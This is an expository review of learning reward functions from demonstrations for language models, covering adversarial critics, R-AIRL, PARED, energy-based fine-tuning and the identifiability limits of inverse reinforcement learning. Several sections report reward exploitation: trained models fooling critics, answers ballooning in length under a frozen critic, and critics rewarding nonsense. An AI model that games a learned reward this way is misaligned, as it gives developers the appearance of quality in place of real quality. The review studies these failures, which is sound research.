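On multiplication of four-digit numbers, critics with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained the model as well as an exact check did. On a version of Countdown in which the model writes its solution into a Python file, a 32-billion-parameter critic outperformed exact checks, but only after 4,000 training steps. Bou and colleagues trained with the critic for longer than they trained the baselines, and reported the best held-out accuracy from each run. The results therefore show that a learned reward can match a verifier, but not that it can do so with as little compute. The reference answers were also short expressions and numbers, so there was little besides correctness for a critic to base its reward on.

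They then tried the method on abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Applicants' real abstracts served as the demonstrations, and the model received only a title. Human scientists and a panel of language models found the trained model's abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts from leading commercial models. The critic rewards resemblance, so this is a fair test of imitation, but it gives little evidence of whether the proposed research was good.

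### R-AIRL scores the reasoning

A critic that learns only to tell who wrote an answer may rely on style or length, which may be unrelated to quality. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar reduce this risk by changing the two groups the critic must tell apart. Their method, R-AIRL, works on demonstrations that include reasoning traces.

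The positive group contains the demonstrations and any model trace that ends in the same answer as the demonstration. The negative group contains the model's other traces and corrupted copies of the demonstrations. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the corruptions flip arithmetic signs, alter numbers or swap the final answer with an intermediate one. For the other two datasets, a language model wrote plausible arguments for wrong options. Both groups therefore contain the model's writing and text that resembles the demonstrator's, so the critic can't reliably tell them apart by authorship alone.

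This also changes where training ends, because the critic's log-ratio now compares the positive and negative groups instead of the demonstrators and the model. Even if the model always reached the demonstrator's answer, the critic would still have corrupted traces to separate out, so the reward need not become constant.

The drawback is greater reliance on the demonstrated answers, which act as an answer key. When they are all correct, checking for agreement is the same as checking for correctness, so R-AIRL receives much the same information as a verifier would provide. When a demonstrated answer is wrong, the critic learns to reward model traces that repeat the error and penalise those that avoid it. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, checking for agreement with the answer key raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 56%. Adding corrupted traces barely changed accuracy but made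 the reward better at ranking the model's answers.

The critic scores individual tokens, each in the context of the text before it. Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions of the reward. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version scores every fifteenth token, and the dense version scores all of them. People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K. Language models wrote those for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and for MedReason, a set of medical exam questions whose reasoning doctors had checked for quality. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions, in per cent:

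| Test and starting model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
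| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparse version of R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings, and the dense version does so in four. Choosing the best version for each setting after seeing the results does not raise the count above seven. The large gains are all on GSM8K, where the sparse version leads SFT by about 14 to 16 points. The other four wins are by at most 2.5 points, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap with those for SFT. On the much harder AIME competition problems, SFT and every version of R-AIRL scored below 5%.

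Fanconi and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback worked worse because scoring every token multiplies the effect of the critic's mistakes. The policy update also discards most of the detail, because it averages each trace's token rewards and applies that average to all of its tokens. A dense critic has a harder classification task without giving the model feedback on individual steps.

### When the reward rises and accuracy does not

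Classification accuracy near 50% means that the model has matched its target if the critic is ideal, but with an imperfect critic it can also mean that the model has found answers that confuse the critic. Fanconi and colleagues tracked the learned reward, the critic's accuracy and the model's accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. In some runs the reward rose or the critic's accuracy fell without any lasting improvement in the model's answers. This happened more often with denser rewards.

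No one could have detected the failure from the reward and the critic's accuracy alone. Fanconi and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each model to keep by its correctness on validation questions, and Cai and colleagues also chose checkpoints by validation performance. These validation results did not go into the training rewards, but a developer whose task has no such measure would have to choose a checkpoint some other way, so the published accuracies probably overstate what that developer would get.

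To reduce the problem, R-AIRL trains the critic alone for 250 steps before the model starts to learn, then updates the critic three times for each update to the model. It also trains the critic on stored examples from recent batches. Capping extreme rewards mattered less. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with different caps and was 58% without one.

### Using the reward after training

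After training, the learned reward can be used to choose between answers. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 traces for each question and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice from the same 16 in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and reward version. The biggest improvement, 17.4 points, came on GSM8K with the dense reward that had performed badly in training. Choosing answers with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below the 70.1% from SFT.

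Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because a developer with 16 answers could take the most common one. For Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, majority voting raised GSM8K accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 11.3 for choosing by the sparse reward and 16.4 for a vote weighted by reward. The reward helps more relative to majority voting when there are few answers. With only two, it added 6.0 points, while majority voting added 0.3.

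The rewards also worked on answers from a model they had not helped to train. Fanconi and colleagues used interval rewards from the Llama and Qwen3 experiments to choose between Qwen2.5-7B's SFT answers. All 18 combinations of source and target beat random choice by 1.9 to 13.0 points, including those in which the reward came from a different subject. So the critics had learned more than how to recognise one model's mistakes. It is unclear from this result what they had learned, but some of it could be general knowledge from pre-training.

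The dense reward is more useful for finding errors. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions and changed one number or operator in each, leaving the final answer unchanged. They predicted that the error was where the reward fell most sharply from one token to the next. With dense rewards, this prediction was within one token of the true position 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. With interval rewards, it was within seven tokens 66% to 86% of the time, but chance would give more than 50% at that tolerance.

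These planted errors resemble the corruptions used to train the critic, so they should be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues did not measure accuracy on such natural mistakes, but they show examples. In one, the reward drops sharply at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4", which they identify as the first wrong step.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Adversarial distillation applies the same method when the demonstrator is a proprietary model whose text is available but whose probabilities are not. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the demonstrator and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the student. As *SODA* (2026) describes it, the student first goes through one pass of SFT while the critic learns, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to score the demonstrator's answer above the student's.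 The two then train against each other. With GPT-4o as the judge, the student scored about as well as its demonstrator on a set of chat prompts, and better than a student trained only by copying.

The critic here replaces a verifier, as it does in RARO; *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead combines the two. Without a verifier as an independent check, training depends heavily on how the algorithm uses the critic's scores, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies as the main difficulty. GRPO usually subtracts the average score for a prompt from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 then become −1 and +1, just as scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would. As the model approaches the demonstrators and the critic's scores become nearly equal, this scaling can turn small errors in the critic into full-sized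 updates. Cai and colleagues left the division out of RARO.

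## Does the reward measure quality or authorship?

A critic learns whatever best separates the demonstrations from the model's answers, and quality may be a small part of that. Suppose 70% of demonstrations are good answers, compared with 50% of the model's. Suppose also that 95% of demonstrations get straight to the point, while 95% of the model's answers open with a stock phrase such as "Certainly!" If the opening has nothing to do with quality, an ideal critic gives these log-ratio rewards:

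| Answer | Direct opening | Stock opening |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.28 | −2.61 |
| Bad | 2.43 | −3.46 |

A bad answer with the demonstrators' kind of opening scores about five units higher than a good answer without it. The ideal critic can still rank two answers that open the same way, because good answers score 0.85 higher than bad ones in each column. But training does little to make a real critic learn this difference. A critic that uses only the opening classifies 95% of answers correctly, and adding quality doesn't improve its accuracy because it never changes a classification.

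The problem is older than language-model fine-tuning, and *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes it in control tasks. Early in training, a critic can use either task-relevant or irrelevant features to distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrations. As the learner improves, the relevant features stop separating the two, so the critic relies more on the irrelevant ones and the learner's performance suffers.

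Text has many features that a critic could use to identify its author but that are irrelevant to its quality. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 93.0% when the prompts limited answers to one short paragraph, to 91.4% when they banned formatting, and to 92.2% when another model paraphrased the answers. Even with the words in random order, it was 88.9%. These tests compared models with one another, not with people, but most of the IRL experiments so far have also used a stronger model as the demonstrator.

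A critic can also reward features much cruder than style. In *Limitation Learning* (2025), a critic trained on dialogue gave its highest rewards to replies made of a word and a question mark, and its lowest to question marks alone. Some nonsensical sequences also earned high rewards.

### Giving both sides the same style

Sun and van der Schaar's *InverseRLignment* gave an early and clear account of this problem for language models. Their remedy is to keep the demonstrations out of the critic's training data altogether:

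1. Train the initial model on the demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have both the initial model and the SFT model answer the prompts.
3. Train a critic with the SFT model's answers as positives and the initial model's as negatives.
4. Sample N answers from the SFT model and keep the one the critic scores highest (best-of-N).

The SFT model is a modified copy of the initial model, so the two should behave similarly in most ways. Their differences should reflect what the SFT model learned from the demonstrations.

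An ideal critic for these two groups would return log(π_SFT/π_init), which is the earlier log-ratio reward with β = 1. A developer could calculate that from the two models without training a critic, so any advantage of the critic must come from learning a simpler rule that generalises better.

Best-of-N then pushes the model further in the direction SFT already moved it. In the earlier two-answer example, SFT raises the probability of answer A from 20% to 50%, and choosing the highest-reward answer from four SFT samples raises it to 94%. As before, this helps only if A is the better answer and not a popular misconception.

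Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on prompts from Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 wrote 25,600 demonstrations for the harmlessness prompts, where a content filter blocked many requests, and 42,700 for the helpfulness prompts. They trained GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how best-of-N with the critic performed against two alternatives.

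| Opponent and task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| SFT model, helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Best-of-N with a preference-trained reward, harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Best-of-N with a preference-trained reward, helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The second pair of rows is the fairer test, because both methods could choose among many answers. The critic used no preference labels, yet it did better on harmlessness than a reward model trained on preference data and slightly worse on helpfulness. However, GPT-4 may have favoured answers that resembled its own, which would help a critic that had learned GPT-4's style.

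They also compared different ways of choosing the critic's training data, this time using publicly available reward models to score the answers. The critic trained on answers from the SFT and initial models did better than critics that used the demonstrations as positives. On harmlessness, its top choice from 50 answers scored 2.33 on average, compared with 1.79 for SFT and 1.70 for GPT-4's demonstrations. SPIN, which treats demonstrations as the better answers, scored at most 1.77. The evaluation capped harmlessness answers at 48 tokens, so the advantage over GPT-4 was shown only for short answers.

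A model's answers before and after SFT share a style only in part. Sun and colleagues' classifier could distinguish the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, although the instruction-tuned version had been through much more than one round of SFT. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, which suggests that both had picked up ChatGPT's habits. An SFT model trained on GPT-4's answers will presumably pick up GPT-4's habits too, and the critic can learn to reward them. Sun and van der Schaar's method removes only the differences in style that SFT fails to copy.

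Other methods change what goes into the two groups. R-AIRL adds some of the model's own reasoning to the positives. *Right in the Right Way* trains its critic only on model answers that pass a verifier, so the critic can't succeed just by spotting obvious errors.

### The same shortcut in preference data

Treating a demonstration as the winner of a comparison doesn't avoid the problem. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying who wrote the answers. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. A linear classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps.

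The models had learned the comparison without learning much about safety. After this training, 56% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in a safety test received the worst possible harmfulness rating. The figure was 16% when Llama wrote both answers and a reward model chose between them. The reward model's judgement accounts for some of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the figure was 30% when a reward model chose from answers by eleven different models.

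Wang and colleagues tried to find the feature responsible, using pairs in which people had chosen the preferred answer from an existing dataset and the model wrote the rejected one. For Llama-2-7B, the rate of harmful answers was 51% with the original pairs, 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. Removing one suspicious feature at a time may achieve little. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly depended on who had written the answers, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

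### Choosing what the critic can measure

Wiliński and colleagues keep the demonstrations as positives but limit what the critic can measure. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma-3-27B, assigns on a scale of 1 to 10
- the shares of the answer devoted to each of five topics, which a statistical model identifies by grouping words that tend to appear together
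- the answer's length in tokens.

The critic is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers:

D = 1 / [1 + exp(−s)]

Here s is a constant plus a weighted sum of the eight features, their squares and the products of each pair, which makes 44 weights. The reward is log D. Unlike a critic that takes the full text as input, this one has a list of weights that a developer can read to see, for example, whether longer answers get a higher reward.

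GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations by answering 2,000 Anthropic-HH prompts twice, once for adults and once for children of about 9 to 13. Its instructions for the children's answers were to refuse when in doubt. Wiliński and colleagues trained a separate critic for each audience. Gemma's helpfulness score ignores safety, so refusing a dangerous request scores only 1 or 2 for helpfulness, but it can score up to 10 for harmlessness. The demonstrations determine how much each score should count for each audience.

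The first test measured how well the critics distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The metric was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen GPT-OSS-20B answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. On prompts not used in training, the adult critic's AUC was 0.833 and the child critic's was 0.910.

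The same critics were much less useful for choosing answers. For each prompt, Wiliński and colleagues sampled 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the one the critic scored highest with a random alternative. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged each pair in both orders, and pairs with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Excluding ties, the critic's choice won 54.1% of comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. The 95% confidence interval for adults was 48.8% to 59.3%, so the adult critic may have been no better than chance.

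Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. A control experiment suggests that authorship was another cause. When GPT-5.1 wrote both groups of answers, with the demonstration instructions for one and neutral instructions for the other, the AUC for the two audiences together fell from 0.875 to 0.676, so much of the original separation came from comparing two different models. Some of that difference could still reflect quality, since GPT-5.1 may write better answers than GPT-OSS-20B even with neutral instructions.

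### Training on the eight features

Wiliński and colleagues then used the reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, either directly or after SFT on the same demonstrations. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original, with Gemini again as the judge.

| Training | Without SFT first | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | not applicable | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
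| Reinforcement learning on Gemma's two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

The third row uses the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, with no critic. Comparing it with PARED shows what the critic adds to those scores. Without SFT first, the critic added nothing, and both methods did worse than SFT alone. After SFT, training directly on the scores made the SFT model worse, and PARED was 12 points ahead of that method. PARED's lead over DPO was smaller, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

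When demonstrations were scarce, PARED's advantage over SFT depended less on whether PARED started from an SFT model. With 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons, PARED without SFT won 64.6%, and PARED after SFT won 65.5%.

### When the critic stops learning

For those results, Wiliński and colleagues updated the critic throughout training. To see why this mattered, they repeated the post-SFT run with the critic frozen. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The model's win rate fell from 79.0% to 58.1%.

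The frozen critic's weights show how this happened. For adults, the weights were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on length squared, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. Those two terms alone make the critic's estimated odds that an answer is a demonstration about eleven times higher at 1,480 tokens than at 532, though products of length with other features also affect the score. In the critic's original training data, longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations, but the critic kept rewarding length after the model's answers had grown far longer than the average demonstration.

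By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, a clear warning sign because it meant the model's answers outscored real demonstrations about 92% of the time.

Updating the critic corrected the problem. Half of the critic's training weight stayed on the original data, and half went to recent model answers and matching demonstrations. When the model's answers grew too long, the extra length became evidence that the model had written them. Average length ended at 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the model won 85.8% of comparisons with the original model.

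Ye and colleagues found the same failure in their distillation experiments, using a critic that was not limited to a few chosen features. When the critic was frozen, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the critic learned alongside the student. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this approach by keeping the student's past answers in the critic's training data, while the student learns only from fresh ones.

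### Results that favour simpler methods

A developer could also have left length out. Without it, the frozen and updated critics did almost equally well:

| Starting point and features | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| SFT model, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| SFT model, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

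So the large benefit of updating the critic came from one feature, length, when training started from the SFT model. When training started from the original model, the frozen critic didn't make answers grow in the same way, even with length included. PARED also seems to have done well without SFT when length was excluded, but Wiliński and colleagues judged the models trained without SFT in a separate batch, so comparisons between the two halves of the table are less reliable.

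Removing length is an easy choice in hindsight, but before training, length looks like a reasonable property to match, and many other features could cause similar trouble. *Right in the Right Way* also reports that a critic exploited length when it read raw stories, and that training was more stable when it read summaries.

PARED's advantage over Gemma's scores did not carry over to another model. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same demonstrations, SFT won 50.1% of comparisons with the original model and PARED after SFT won 61.8%. Reinforcement learning on the two scores won 75.9%. Here, weighting the features based on the demonstrations produced a worse reward than a plain average of two of them.

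With prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, the Qwen model's win rate was 71.7% after PARED alone, 66.6% after SFT followed by PARED, and 56.1% after SFT alone. This supports PARED over SFT but reverses the earlier finding that SFT should come first.

It is also unclear why PARED improved the SFT model. If the reward works by making the model resemble the demonstrators, the two sets of features should move closer together. When training began from the original Qwen model, a measure of the distance between them fell by 69%. But when training began from the SFT model, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the win rate rose, so better matching on these features can't explain the gain. The reward may have pushed the model towards better answers than the demonstrators', or towards answers that Gemini scores higher for reasons other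 than quality, such as being slightly longer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations without a second judge or human ratings.

### Matching features without a critic

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do without the critic. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), runs each answer through a frozen copy of the starting model and records the activations, the values the model's layers compute, at points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. EBFT trains the model so that the average activations for its own answers match those for the demonstration.

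If φ(y) is the list for answer y, the reward for a model answer ŷ is

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the model's other answers)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a larger number when the lists are alike. The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration. The second penalises similarity to the model's other answers, which helps keep the answers varied.

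In a simplified case, every answer has features (1, 0) or (0, 1). The demonstration is (1, 0), and the model writes each kind half the time, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). An answer like the demonstration earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the other kind earns 0 − 1 = −1. Once the model writes only the first kind, that kind earns 2 − 2 = 0. The reward shrinks as the model's answers come to match the demonstration, as it does with an ideal critic.

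During training, the model writes only eight tokens at a time, starting from many different points in each demonstration. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for translation. The programming demonstrations were reference solutions from the public dataset OpenCodeInstruct in one experiment and raw Python code in a second. The translation demonstrations were human-curated sentence pairs. The table shows each method's best result when the model always chooses its most probable next token.

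| Demonstrations and measure | Before | SFT | EBFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming solutions, accuracy on coding tests | 48.4% | 48.3% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Raw Python code, accuracy on coding tests | 47.3% | 50.4% | 54.8% | not applicable |
| Translations, COMET score | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded programs for passing all unit tests and translations for word overlap with the reference. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality. On programming, EBFT did as well as training with a verifier, without using one, and it also worked on raw code that had no tests. On translation, it did slightly better than SFT.

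EBFT avoids one cause of the authorship problem because it doesn't use a classifier to find the most revealing difference and turn it into a reward. But activations reflect wording and format as well as meaning, so EBFT still teaches the demonstrators' style. The features may also not need to contain much information about quality. Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and using a larger model to compute the features made little difference.

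EBFT's gains may instead come from better imitation. On held-out programming solutions, the model's average −log probability per token was 0.207 after EBFT and 0.289 after SFT, so EBFT did better even on the measure SFT optimises directly. A method that imitates demonstrations more accurately should also reproduce their mistakes more accurately. EBFT also doesn't give the developer a reusable reward, because its reward formula needs a demonstration for every prompt it scores.

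### What a choice of features assumes

Choosing the features in advance stops a critic from rewarding anything else, such as a favourite opening phrase, unless it affects one of those features. It also makes the reward easier to inspect and correct, as the length weights showed. But the developer has to know which properties matter and be able to measure them.

Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features gives this a precise form. If the squares of the weights add up to no more than 1, the demonstrators' average reward can't exceed the model's by more than

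‖average φ of demonstrations − average φ of model answers‖

where the bars mean the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. If average helpfulness differs by 0.03, average harmlessness by 0.04 and everything else matches, the model falls short by at most 0.05. The guarantee depends on the list being complete. If correctness matters but isn't a feature, the distance can be zero while the model gets every fact wrong.

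PARED's critic checks squares and products as well as these averages. Wiliński and colleagues show that it can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of all 44 terms match. Two sets of answers could match on all of them and still differ in accuracy, provided Gemma gave them the same helpfulness scores. For example, the critic might not distinguish a medical answer with the wrong dose from one with the right dose.

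The features can also reveal who wrote an answer. PARED's topic shares depend on which words an answer uses, and Sun and colleagues found that word choice alone identifies a chatbot most of the time. The helpfulness score may reflect authorship less directly, because it depends on another language model, which may score some writers' styles higher than others. Much of the reward's information about quality comes from that model rather than from the demonstrations.

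Finally, listing good features doesn't ensure that the critic will reward them. GPT-5.1 was a much stronger writer than the 3-billion-parameter model that learned from it, so its demonstrations were usually a useful guide. If the demonstrators were less helpful than the model, the critic would learn to penalise helpfulness. With named features, a developer could spot this and reverse the weight, but would have to decide that the demonstrators were wrong.

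## Can a good reward be recovered from poor demonstrators?

Demonstrators' answers alone aren't enough to determine that the demonstrators are wrong. When someone writes down a popular misconception, a developer can't tell from the text whether the person believes it, made a slip or meant to mislead. Every method for learning a good reward from poor demonstrations therefore adds an assumption about how the demonstrators go wrong. The methods differ mainly in what a developer must know in advance.

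### Values and mistakes look alike

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this problem by describing a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and must infer both R and p from it.

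With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator always repeats a certain misconception. All of these explanations fit:

| What the demonstrator wants | How the demonstrator chooses |
|---|---|
| True answers | Picks what seems true, but has a false belief |
| Exactly what the demonstrator writes | Picks the best answer every time |
| Nothing in particular | Writes the same answers whatever the reward |
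| Anything except what the demonstrator writes | Picks the worst answer every time |

More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the observer in this analysis already knows exactly how the person behaves. The ambiguity can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier proof to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could have.

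The sensible explanation is probably not the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. For the explanations in the last three rows of the table, that program contains little more than a description of the behaviour and a short rule such as "pick the best". For the sensible explanation in the top row, it must also describe the person's biases, which can be very detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

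Choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Negative noise levels caused the same problem in the earlier example of a careful writer and a careless one.

The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is supported by examples rather than a proof. But the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

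### What a correct model leaves open

Even when the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses, several rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed". In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data.

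A perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. If this person always writes answer A, answer B could be slightly worse or disastrous. A demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy formula reveals more by making mistakes. An observer who knows the formula can tell how much worse B and C are from how often this person writes them.

Two kinds of ambiguity remain even then. One comes from the state function Φ described earlier, whose effects cancel along an answer. The other comes from moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose an agent's search tool returns a useful page half the time and a broken link half the time. A reward of 1 for the page and 0 for the link makes searching worth 0.5, and so does swapping the two rewards. If answering from memory is worth 0.4, both versions explain why the demonstrator searches.

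This doesn't matter while the tool stays the same. But if repairs raise the share of useful pages to 90%, searching is worth 0.9 under the sensible reward and 0.1 under the other, which would now favour answering from memory. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be almost unconstrained in a new environment if the outcomes of enough actions change. Ordinary text generation avoids this problem because adding a token has only one possible outcome, but agents still face it.

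### When the assumed errors are wrong

No formula describes human behavior exactly. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this matters less for imitation, where a recovered reward only has to help the model copy well. For the model to improve on a poor demonstrator, the reward has to capture what the person was trying to do.

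In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a method that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in the formula. Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of noisy choice, tolerates some. Assuming every action has some chance of being taken, the model still identifies the best actions when its pattern of errors is wrong, if and only if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every situation. To recover the whole ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about the noise level.

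For complete answers, Boltzmann rationality is the same as the maximum-entropy formula with a neutral reference model. The people in the earlier example, who are right 45% of the time, satisfy the condition for finding the best answer if their errors are spread across many different wrong answers, but not if they all make the same mistake.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a very small change in behaviour can imply a very different reward. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and β = 1. Demonstrators write A 50.5% of the time if its reward is 0.02 higher than B's, and 49.5% of the time if it is 0.02 lower. A shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Estimating A's share to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 demonstrations.

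A slight bias may reflect a preference too weak to matter to anyone, but it could also reflect one that people care about a great deal, because very erratic demonstrators behave almost at random. With β = 50, a full unit of reward produces the same 50.5%.

A small mistake about the discount on later rewards can also have large effects. Let Φ be 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 990 on entering the state and subtracts 1,000 on leaving it one step later, so the discounted total is zero and the change can't be detected from behaviour. Without a discount, the same change lowers the total reward for passing through the state by 10. Language-model training rarely discounts within an answer, so this is mainly a risk for agents. These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them, if the true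 reward is still among those allowed.

### Ranking the demonstrations

A ranking lets a method learn what separates better demonstrations from worse ones. Suppose three poor summaries contain one, two and three of a document's five main facts, and someone ranks those with more facts higher. Copying all three equally would produce summaries with two facts on average. A reward fitted to the ranking could increase with each extra fact, and so score a five-fact summary above anything the demonstrators wrote.

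*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) uses this idea in a method called T-REX. A neural network scores every state in a demonstration, and the Bradley-Terry formula is used to train it to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher total scores. A few demonstrations provide few pairs to compare, so T-REX compares short clips and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some of these labels are wrong because a bad attempt can contain a good stretch, but the clips provide many more pairs for training.

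The researchers tested T-REX on Atari games and three simulated robots that had to run forward. The robot demonstrations came from copies of an agent saved while it trained on the true reward, and the same reward was used to rank them. For the HalfCheetah robot, the poorest set contained only the worst nine attempts. The researchers trained a reward network on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips. Agents trained on the learned reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX also worked despite substantial errors in the ranking, and it could learn from a novice's attempts over time, with later attempts ranked above earlier ones.

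These demonstrators were easy to rank because they were all partway to mastering the same skill. People with different specialities may have no overall ranking. A ranking also doesn't show which difference made one demonstration better than another. If the three summaries grew longer as they gained facts, the network might learn to reward length.

D-REX, a 2020 follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum, doesn't need a human ranking. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the algorithm copies the demonstrators, adds different amounts of noise to the copied policy and ranks noisier behaviour lower. This makes sense for a running robot, but it can fail when demonstrators share a misconception. If they get two-choice questions right 20% of the time, replacing half of their answers with coin tosses raises accuracy to 35%, but D-REX would rank the noisier answers lower.

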